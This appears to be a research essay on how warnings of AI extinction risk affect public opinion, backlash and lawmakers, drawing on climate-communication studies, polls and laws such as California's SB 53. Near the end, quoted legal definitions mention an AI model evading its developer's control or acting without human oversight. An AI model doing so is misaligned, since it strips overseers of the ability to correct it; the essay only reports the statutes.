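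The tree-planting result is less discouraging than it looks. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and people may set aside limited time for a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the reductions remained, but five exercises, not including the gloomy message, now appeared to increase planting. More than half of the control group (53 per cent) also finished all eight pages, so there was no room for improvement in that half of the sample.

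A strikingly large number of people also did the whole task. The sample was probably more willing than most, since it excluded people who failed a trial run, but the task also needed no planning and was certain to produce a tree. Few people do anything as demanding as activism without such help. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* cites an estimate that fewer than one person in 10,000 takes part in grassroots climate advocacy or activism, although average belief in climate change across the 63 countries was about 86 out of 100.

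Something similar happens with AI and employment. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and others read nothing. All respondents then said whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

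| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced "mobilization potential", though the study's subtitle attributes this effect to politicising AI in general. An optimistic statement might well reassure people that they don't need a petition. The pessimistic statement, which is closer to a warning, changed opinion the most but did not significantly affect people's willingness to sign.

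Almost 43 per cent of the sample said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did. Some may have lost interest because the link came at the end of the survey, after more questions. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement affected how many people signed. Its effect on opinion did not last. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences in policy views between those who had read different statements.

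Losing a job to a machine is an old, easily imagined danger that does not involve anyone's death, and people who worry about it also tend to do little. The gap between opinion and action is therefore not limited to the risk of extinction, so an explanation that applies only to extinction can account for at most part of it.

### Thoughts of death

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public over AI because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The paper infers all three reasons from other research. In the paper's own test, 1,063 Americans chose between 18 messages about AI, and the messages on existential risk did worst. The test did not measure why, so those messages could have done badly for any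 of the three reasons or because people did not believe them.

Plausible reasoning has often been wrong in this field. In an experiment linked to the climate tournament, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict how each exercise would affect Americans. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting.

The argument about death comes from terror management theory. It holds that awareness of death makes people so anxious that they push the thought away, and then protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. In the standard experiment, one group writes about their own death and another about something else, often dental pain. After a short distraction, both groups judge an essay that criticises their country. If the theory is right, the people who wrote about death should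 judge it more harshly.

For decades the results looked impressive. A well-known review of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35, which psychologists would call a moderate effect. Later work has been much less kind:

- Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, combined 64 results on whether reminders of death change how people respond to social norms. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. After corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.
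- Klein, Cook and colleagues, in *Many Labs 4*, could not reproduce a classic result, with or without help from the original researchers. Across 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 people, the effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.
- *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* adds two more failures, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

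*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five further failures, including one in a study about extinction. In that study, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, while others wrote about their own death, the loss of all their friends and family, or dental pain. The extinction group responded much like the dental pain group. In a later analysis, the extinction group judged the critical essay more harshly than people who had written about their own death, but this was one barely significant result among many. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a modest effect.

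For *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and found that reminders of death prompted thoughts of death. The reminders worked better without the delay that supporters of the theory had usually thought necessary. However, researchers have struggled to reproduce the next step, in which these thoughts make people defend their view of the world.

Terror management theory fits The Argument's poll poorly, because people who defend themselves against the idea of extinction should call it unlikely, and these voters called it likely. The climate participants also became more willing to spread information after a gloomy message, which is hard to reconcile with avoiding the subject. Avoidance might still explain why people rarely dwell on a danger they accept, but none of these experiments tested that.

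Trippenbach and colleagues also give an example that makes it harder to blame inaction on thoughts of death. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and attribute its success to many viewers' memories of the Second World War. That may be right, but few films remind people of death more bluntly. If this one still mobilised viewers, thoughts of death cannot be much of a barrier on their own.

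### Fast growth and distant dangers

People easily underestimate exponential growth. Suppose AI's abilities doubled every six months. After five years they would be 1,024 times as great, but someone who expected every six months to add the same amount as the first would predict only 11 times. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly educated people make this mistake. They suggest that this is why stories about AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic, but they cite no experiment that links the mistake to inaction over AI.

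Some poll results fit the suggestion that people have underestimated how fast AI is growing. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing more slowly. A run of surprising products could have had the same effect.

Underestimating growth explains disbelief better than it explains apathy. A person who expects slow progress should think AI is unlikely to cause extinction, or unlikely to do so soon. Some of the 27 per cent may have had a distant date in mind, and this bias could help explain their lack of urgency. It explains very little about those who expected extinction within their lifetimes.

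A more promising explanation is that people do not see the danger in their own lives. Jain and a colleague argue that this keeps AI's dangers theoretical for voters. They note that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI. This evidence compares industries rather than voters, and people might want to protect manufacturing for other reasons. Quinnipiac's poll also gives the explanation some support, since only 21 per cent of Americans thought AI already affected their daily lives a lot.

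Making an issue personal seems to help with attention and belief, but its effect on effort is much less certain. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, people became most willing to share news after writing about why it mattered to them or to people close to them. Telling people their own carbon footprint, however, did not motivate them to act. In the 63-country tournament, the exercise that made climate change feel closer strengthened belief the most but appeared to reduce tree planting.

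People can also change their political views without feeling personally threatened. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, readers of the pessimistic statement became 12 points more likely to mention job losses when giving reasons for or against political intervention. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Readers appeared to worry more about society than about themselves, which may have been enough to change their opinions but not to get their signatures.

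### Numbness to large numbers

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for when people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. In experiments on charitable giving, people have given more to help one named child than to help the millions described in statistics. If the same thing happens with extinction, the deaths of eight billion people may feel little worse than those of eight million, and a warning that relies on the total will move people less than its author expects.

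People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of AI's immediate harms. Numbing might explain this, or it may be a result of the rating scale. The experiment in which descriptions of suffering reduced Americans' support for using nuclear weapons also fits the numbing explanation, since Slovic's account suggests that people feel more for individual victims than for totals.

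Numbness cannot be the only reason people do nothing. If it were, a message that stirred their emotions should have made them try harder. The gloomy climate message was designed to arouse negative emotions, but people who read it planted fewer trees, even though they shared more. To test this directly for AI, researchers could give different groups the same warning with one million, one billion or eight billion deaths, and record how they felt and what they did.

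### Doubt that anything would help

Low efficacy differs from the other explanations because people may be right that acting would make little difference. Suppose that a letter to a politician has one chance in 100 million of tipping a decision that would remove a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Writing it would reduce your own chance of being killed by AI by one in a billion, which would hardly justify the effort. But the same reduction applies to all eight billion people alive, so the letter would save eight lives on average. Whether it is reasonable to do nothing therefore depends on how much you care about strangers, and on whether the chance of success is anywhere near one in 100 million. Most people have no idea what that chance is, and warnings about AI seldom include an estimate.

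Researchers who study political action on climate change distinguish several kinds of efficacy. People may doubt that they can take part in politics, that officials would listen, or that a policy would reduce the danger even if it passed. Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman, who also tested the phrase "climate emergency", studied these beliefs in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (2016). According to *What motivates people to defend science*, they found that people who felt able to act and thought action would work were more inclined to sign petitions, contact officials and attend rallies. The study measured intentions, though, and the Change.org petitions show that few people may act on their intentions even by the end of a survey.

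People's belief that they can make a difference also seems to affect whether worry leads them to act. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* reports that the link between worrying about the climate and saving energy at home depends on whether people expect their efforts to achieve anything. The finding is a correlation, so people who already save energy may have persuaded themselves that it helps.

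The best experimental evidence comes from *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one told people that they could make a difference together and that taking action feels good. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Because the message combined both ideas, part of the increase may be due to telling people that action feels good.

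The 63-country tournament also tested a message about effective collective action, which increased support for climate policies but did not lead people to plant more trees. The kind of action may explain the difference. Each page of the digit task was certain to pay for a tree, so nobody needed convincing that the effort would work, though people might have doubted that one tree could do much about global warming. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the gloomy message may have discouraged people in this way, by making the problem look too big for individual effort, but they did not test the idea. Advocacy depends much more on what other people do, so a reason to think that others will join in may matter more. Action on AI is mostly advocacy, since a private citizen can do little about the danger except press companies and governments to act.

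## When warnings of catastrophe produce backlash

Warnings of catastrophe can reduce trust in the speaker and give opponents something to attack, but researchers have seldom found that they make people less worried about the danger. Backlash occurs when people who hear a warning end up believing it less, supporting action less or trusting the speaker less than if they had never heard it. A warning that leaves someone's views unchanged has not produced backlash, although critics of alarming language often count such cases as evidence of it.

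There are at least four kinds, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind | What happens | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Listeners feel pushed and move the other way | In an experiment, people who get the warning end up less concerned or less willing to act than people who don't |
| Loss of credibility | Listeners trust the speaker less, whatever they think of the danger | The same claim earns more trust in milder words, or trust falls after a warning fails to come true |
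| Sorting | One political side takes up the warning and the other turns against it | The same people's views move apart once they link the warning with one side |
| Counter-attack | Opponents use the warning to discredit the speaker or defeat a policy | The attack itself changes opinions, votes or funding |

Reactance and lost credibility can appear within minutes, so experiments can detect them. Sorting and counter-attack take months or years, and there is much less evidence about them.

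### Dire messages and belief in a fair world

*When Visual Communication Backfires* sets out reactance theory, which holds that an attempt to persuade people threatens their sense that they are free to choose, and that they may restore it by doing the opposite. Climate appeals risk this reaction because they often call for sacrifices. In Switzerland, 81 per cent of residents said they would pay more for local and seasonal products, but only 40 per cent said they would give up their car. Warnings about AI or nuclear war mostly call for rules on companies and governments, so they should threaten the listener's own freedom less.

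The best-known experiments on dire warnings, reported in Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), used messages about global warming to test a different motive for disbelief. Many people like to think that the world is fair and orderly. A message about terrible suffering contradicts this, and they can keep their belief by deciding that the message is wrong. The first experiment measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. For the second, the researchers recruited 45 people online and used a sentence-unscrambling task to prime ideas about whether the world is just, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*.

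Among people who believed strongly in a just world, a dire message increased scepticism about climate change when it presented the problem as unsolvable and reduced scepticism when it offered solutions. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern. Since both messages were dire, the result is a reason to avoid presenting a problem as hopeless, more than a reason to avoid describing a catastrophe. It fits the idea that fear works better when people are also told what would help.

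The samples were far too small to settle the matter. If the 45 participants in the second experiment were in two equal groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues later called the original studies underpowered and proposed a set of replications with 6,860 participants, described in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They also noted that public opinion on the climate had shifted since 2011. The original finding should therefore carry little weight on its own.

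### A few grave adjectives

One experiment found a backlash against wording alone. In *How to talk about climate change* (Chan, 2022), 762 Americans read a passage on the effects of climate change, and half of them saw a version with extra words such as "serious" and "grave". These readers said they were less likely to eat local food, take public transport or save water, and the drop was largest among Republicans. Chan and a co-author, Jack Lin, attribute the larger drop among Republicans to reactance, because Republicans scored higher on a measure of how much people dislike having their freedom restricted. The experiment did not randomise party or reactance, so some other difference between the parties might be responsible.

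Their result is hard to reconcile with the much larger experiments by Goldwert and colleagues, in which changing the name for climate change made no difference on the left or the right. The results may differ because a name only identifies the subject, whereas a string of adjectives also conveys how readers should feel about it. "Civilisational risk" is a name, so it may irritate readers less than a text that repeatedly stresses how grave the danger is.

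The combined evidence does not support Chan's further claim that Republican-leaning people become less likely to act after reading that 97 per cent of prominent scientists accept human-caused climate change. Rode et al. (2022) pooled 20 experiments on such messages, with 19,200 participants, and found a small average shift of 0.09 standard deviations towards accepting climate change. The effect did not differ significantly by political affiliation, and the experiments showed little sign of a backfire.

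*Psychological Reactance From Reading Basic Facts on Climate Change* (2019) reports reactance to the same kind of message, but only among people who question whether climate change exists. The two findings are compatible, because people can resent a message without changing their views.

Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, likewise found no significant backfire from their climate intervention at any level of ideology or belief, and the gains were, if anything, larger among conservatives. However, the study included few strong disbelievers, who are the most likely to react badly. In the 63-country tournament, the gloomy message reduced policy support among people with weaker belief in climate change. If warnings about AI produce a similar reaction, it will probably come from people who already think the danger is nonsense.

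### How manipulative a headline seems

Strong language can reduce trust without changing what people think of the danger. In Feldman and Hart's experiment, "climate emergency" had this effect on trust in news organisations. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, asked 521 British adults to rate how manipulative various headlines were, from 1 to 7. About half had first watched a short video about emotional manipulation in the news, which included the example of replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". The others had watched a video about drawing.

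| Average rating | Ordinary climate headlines | Doom headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, drawing video | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Left-leaning people, drawing video | 2.71 | 3.99 |
| Right-leaning people, drawing video | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| Everyone, manipulation video | 3.33 | 5.34 |

Among people who saw the drawing video, right-leaning readers found ordinary climate headlines about as manipulative as left-leaning readers found the doom headlines. Softer wording would help with both groups, but right-leaning readers would still be fairly suspicious. They seem to distrust the subject, or the people who usually write about it, more than the wording.

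O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people who rated doom headlines as more manipulative intended to do less for the environment. Each extra point on the manipulation scale was associated with intentions 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. They suggest that doom messaging may undermine action. But all participants saw the doom headlines, so there was no comparison group that hadn't seen them, and people who already cared little about the climate may have been quicker to see manipulation.

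The video offers a rough check. It raised the manipulation rating of doom headlines by 0.94 points, which at that rate should have lowered intentions by about 0.12. Instead, people who watched it had slightly higher intentions, at 3.32 compared with 3.28. The video may have encouraged them in some other way that offset the loss. A simpler reading is that finding a headline manipulative does not by itself make people less willing to act.

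### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, while 26 per cent disagreed. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey of 1,101 Americans. The 342 people who disagreed gave their reasons in their own words, sometimes more than one, and the researchers sorted these into categories.

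| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Approximate share of all 1,101 |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is incapable of such harm | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

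Many people in the largest group objected to the statement grouping AI with threats such as nuclear war. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Others would have put climate change first. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43 per cent compared with 28 per cent).

The comparison with nuclear war may therefore have reduced support for the statement, though not necessarily concern about AI. "Alongside" could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. People who rejected the first meaning might have accepted the second. But without the comparison, some readers might have thought the statement was about job losses.

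Only the 23.4 per cent explicitly rejected extinction, and several of them worried about other harms, such as governments using AI against their own people. A phrase like "civilisational risk" might win over this group. If all of them had agreed to a milder statement, agreement in the whole sample would have risen by about seven percentage points. That is close to an upper limit, since some had other objections too and a vaguer statement might have lost supporters elsewhere. Rethink also warns that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations.

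None of this shows a backlash. Rethink did not measure what people thought before they read the statement, so the 342 may have disagreed with it all along. To find out whether the comparison drives people away, researchers would have to show some people the statement with the comparison and others the statement without it, then ask both groups how much they worry about AI.

### Crying wolf

One person who disagreed remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and added, "here we are 39 years later". The fear, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, is that each warning that doesn't come true makes the next one easier to ignore.

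The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of recent warnings had been false alarms. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had made little difference to whether people left for the second. People seem able to forgive a false alarm when they can see that the storm was real but changed course.

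Extinction warnings lack this advantage because the danger is usually not visible. People can also never see such a warning come true, so every one they remember will look like a false alarm or, at best, a near miss.

How much trust a speaker deserves to lose depends on what they said. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker is well informed or a crank whose warnings have nothing behind them. The speaker gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, and ten years pass safely. The listener's confidence that the speaker was well informed should now be:

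(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

When a decade passes without catastrophe, a speaker who gave a modest estimate of the risk loses little credibility. The listener's confidence in the speaker falls only from 50 to 47 per cent, because a safe decade was the likely outcome even if the speaker was right. If the speaker had given a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe, the same calculation would leave the listener's confidence at about 5 per cent.

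Listeners may remember the catastrophe in a warning and forget how likely it was said to be. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If this hasn't happened by 2030, many people will probably remember it as a failed prediction, even though Coxon wrote "could".

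Some commentators already treat older warnings this way. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) opens with an account of experts demanding a halt to out-of-control AI development, then reveals that it describes an open letter from March 2023. That letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no date for a disaster, so its warning has not failed. Even so, the opening leaves the reader feeling that the alarm is an old one.

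### The charge that doom is advertising

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, also complains that warnings of catastrophe can help AI companies attract investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. Describing AI as a threat to human survival makes it sound powerful. As Serazio puts it, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Coxon insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to.

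Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, objects that few people want to buy something that might kill them. Smith imagines a salesman offering a microwave oven with a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. The range matches the estimates Smith attributes to Sam Altman (about 2 per cent) and Dario Amodei (25 per cent). Smith believes the executives' fears are sincere, and notes that the more worried ones have pushed harder for a pause or regulation.

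Serazio and Smith may both be right, because they have different buyers in mind. Talk of extinction may well put off households, while investors take it to mean that the company is close to building something immensely valuable. Smith concedes part of the commercial case by suggesting that the companies' real pitch is that their AI is less likely to kill people than a rival's. Neither writer offers evidence that warnings have raised sales or share prices. Investment in AI grew enormously after the 2023 letter, but better products could explain that.

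The charge also fits some speakers much better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement later that month. Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute sells no AI and wants companies to stop building superintelligent systems, though Soares has a book to sell. Coxon gave up a job. If extinction warnings were only a sales technique, it would be odd for so many people with no AI to sell to make them. Even when a speaker has a commercial motive, the warning may still be true.

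If most people hear warnings of extinction from chief executives, they may distrust the idea because they distrust the source. In message tests by Engagious (2026), warnings from company heads were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

YouGov polling provides the clearest sign of political sorting. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives.

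These figures don't show conservatives turning against the warnings, since a one-point change is well within the range of chance. But AI advanced rapidly in those three years, which might have been expected to worry everyone. Conservatives may have been unmoved throughout, or there may have been a backlash, in which the advances worried them but something else calmed them by about the same amount.

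Vocabulary is a weak explanation for the backlash. In spring 2023 YouGov asked people how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Despite this blunt wording, conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals. So they had no fixed aversion to talk of extinction, although the way campaigners and journalists later used such language might have created one.

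Party cues, meaning the signals people take from politicians they trust, seem a more plausible explanation. In this period President Trump promoted the rapid development of AI, and several technology executives publicly allied themselves with him. Both would tend to make liberals more suspicious of AI and conservatives less so. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar party divide that September. Fifty-three per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

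The divide may also come from the wider politics of technology. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reports that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, in a question that did not name AI. Many of them were probably thinking of AI anyway. But a liberal who dislikes technology companies over jobs, surveillance or data centres may give a gloomier answer to any question about their products, including one about extinction.

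The YouGov series cannot separate these explanations because they all predict the same two trends. It compares two moments three years apart, and the technology, the government and the warnings all changed in between. The people who call themselves liberal may have changed too. An experiment could tell us more by attributing the same warning to a Republican senator for some readers and a Democratic senator for others, and by calling the danger "extinction" for half of each group and "civilisational risk" for the other half. If the senator's party affected responses more than the label did, campaigners would do better to look for new messengers than new words.

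The political sides can line up differently in Britain. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. Voters for Reform UK, a party of the populist right, tended to be the most likely to mention AI. Rethink advises caution because these voters mentioned climate change less often, which left more room for an unusual answer among their three. Even so, nothing in the survey suggests that people on the right must find the idea of extinction from AI ridiculous.

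### "Doomer"

Opponents of a warning can attack the people who give it. The word "doomer" circulated in the 2000s on internet forums about peak oil, whose members expected fuel shortages to bring down industrial society. In 2018 it became the name of a cartoon of a despairing young man. Climate campaigners took up the related word "doomism" to criticise people on their own side who say it is too late to act. O'Boyle and colleagues cite the concern that such messages could delay action by convincing people that nothing will help.

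In arguments about AI, "doomer" is usually a label that opponents apply. In August 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. The word now covers both people who think disaster is nearly certain and people who give it a 10 per cent chance and want a law to reduce that risk. The second group are not fatalists, since they would not campaign if they thought the outcome was settled. Using one word for both groups means critics can answer the most extreme prediction without addressing the moderate one.

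It is uncertain whether name-calling of this kind changes anyone's mind, but the British experiment suggests that it could. After watching one short video, people pressed the dislike button on an average of 1.08 of the four doom headlines in a simulated social media feed, up from 0.61, and shared fewer of them. O'Boyle and colleagues wanted to protect people from manipulation, but a lobbyist could use a similar video to make people suspicious of an accurate but strongly worded warning.

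Critics can use research on backlash to discredit the warnings it studies. First Things published *Global Warming Hysteria*, a commentary on Feinberg and Willer's paper, with a subtitle saying that scientists "admit" hysteria undermines belief in warming. Feinberg and Willer do suggest that less dire messages might persuade more people, but they accept that the scientific evidence for global warming is mounting. The commentator treated their advice on how to communicate the danger as an admission that the danger was exaggerated.

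### Emergency language and emergency powers

A more serious objection is that calling something a threat to human survival may help governments justify almost anything. Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when leaders present an issue as a matter of survival and so remove it from ordinary political argument. Cremer and Kemp think the dominant approach to existential risk may be particularly vulnerable to securitisation, because some of its moral assumptions can support exceptional measures.

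The arithmetic behind their worry is simple. They cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Suppose that an emergency measure, such as mass surveillance of laboratories, would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. Multiplying the two gives:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰

The measure would be worth ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. If a government accepts this reasoning, no ordinary loss of liberty can outweigh even a tiny reduction in risk, and nobody can check whether the reduction was one in a million or zero.

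People who worry about existential risk can reply that a permanent world dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, so anyone who uses that definition must count the danger that emergency powers never end. Surveillance that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million but raised the risk of lasting tyranny by two in a million would increase existential risk overall, so the same reasoning would count against it. This is a good reply in theory, but it is less reassuring in a crisis, when officials can describe the catastrophe vividly and the loss of liberty seems temporary.

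Changing the label to "civilisational" would not remove the objection and might strengthen it. Critics can ask whether a measure addresses extinction because the word has a clear meaning. But there is no agreed threshold for a civilisational threat, so officials could apply the phrase to almost anything, as the US government's talk of "civilizational erasure" suggests.

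## How lawmakers and officials respond to the vocabulary

Lawmakers have written "catastrophic risk" into statutes, but their definitions can include events far smaller than those a scholar of existential risk would call catastrophic. Nobody knows whether blunter words such as "extinction" make lawmakers more willing to act. No published experiment seems to have varied the name of a danger in messages to legislators, and most accounts of what persuades legislators come from people trying to influence them.

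Legislators who want a law on existential risk have to say which events it covers, which department will handle them and why voters should accept the cost. "Extinction" is easy to define, but a duty to report is useful only if it covers earlier events. "Civilisational risk" is harder to define, and without a threshold no company could tell whether it had broken the rule.

### Experiments on legislators

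The largest relevant experiment took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank helping with the study. The researchers then counted clicks on further material and sign-ups for a webinar.

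Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that, compared with a control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to favour either. These are relative increases, so if ten offices in every hundred had responded to the control email, 13 or 14 would have responded to a story. The stories covered subjects such as rivalry with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. The study did not test talk of extinction, and it measured clicks, which show attention at most and in many offices probably came from an assistant.

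Hearings record much of the vocabulary lawmakers hear, but they are a poor guide to which words persuade them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. If senators picked up the industry's way of talking, that may be because they heard mostly from its representatives.

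Public alarm may not reach lawmakers in the form campaigners hope for. *Is technology governance changing?* (2024) found that the public influenced policymakers' attention to AI only when discussing its economic side. Voters have since become much more worried about AI, so this may have changed.

### What local officials worried about

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. They asked about 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050. Most officials expected more surveillance (83 per cent), more misinformation (69 per cent), weaker data security (64 per cent) and more political polarisation (59 per cent), and 56 per cent thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely. Extinction was not among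 the 17 effects, so the survey doesn't measure how many officials feared it.

Support for government regulation of AI among officials rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction during the second survey or shortly before or after it. It is unclear whether such warnings contributed to the rise, because Hatz and her colleagues found no significant change in officials' expectations about any of the specific effects of AI, and the two surveys questioned different people. Officials may simply have heard much more about AI and decided that it needed oversight.

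In the two surveys combined, 57 per cent of local officials thought their government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and over half did not feel well enough informed to make one. Officials can do little with a warning, however alarming, if it doesn't identify a power they hold.

The survey also included a small experiment. Hatz and colleagues asked some officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100, before asking whether AI's effect on the United States up to that year would be good or bad. This prompt made answers 0.12 points more optimistic on a five-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.27. Schubert and colleagues' reminder about the long term had a much clearer effect, but it described what extinction would destroy, while the officials' prompt mentioned only children growing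 old.

### Sixty deaths under four laws

The lowest threshold scholars have proposed for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths. California and New York set theirs at just over 50 people killed or seriously injured.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by several conditions, all of which must hold:

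1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.
3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

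New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Both states' definitions exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and information that anyone could find in similar form without an AI model.

Suppose a frontier model gives someone expert help in making a nerve agent, and 60 people die when the attacker releases it in a railway station.

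| Law | Term | Does the attack meet the definition? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Yes, unless similar information was available elsewhere | The developer reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Yes, with the same exception | The developer reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
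| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Probably, though the definition has no death toll | The developer reports a "serious incident", for which one death is enough |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | No | No duty arises for the developer |

Now suppose the 60 are hospital patients who die because an AI system recommended the wrong doses. Neither state would call this catastrophic, even if 6,000 died, because the model did not help with a weapon, escape control or do anything resembling murder. In American state law, "catastrophic" therefore describes a type of misconduct as much as an amount of harm. The European Union would still treat the deaths as a serious incident, but would count them as a systemic risk only if the danger was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

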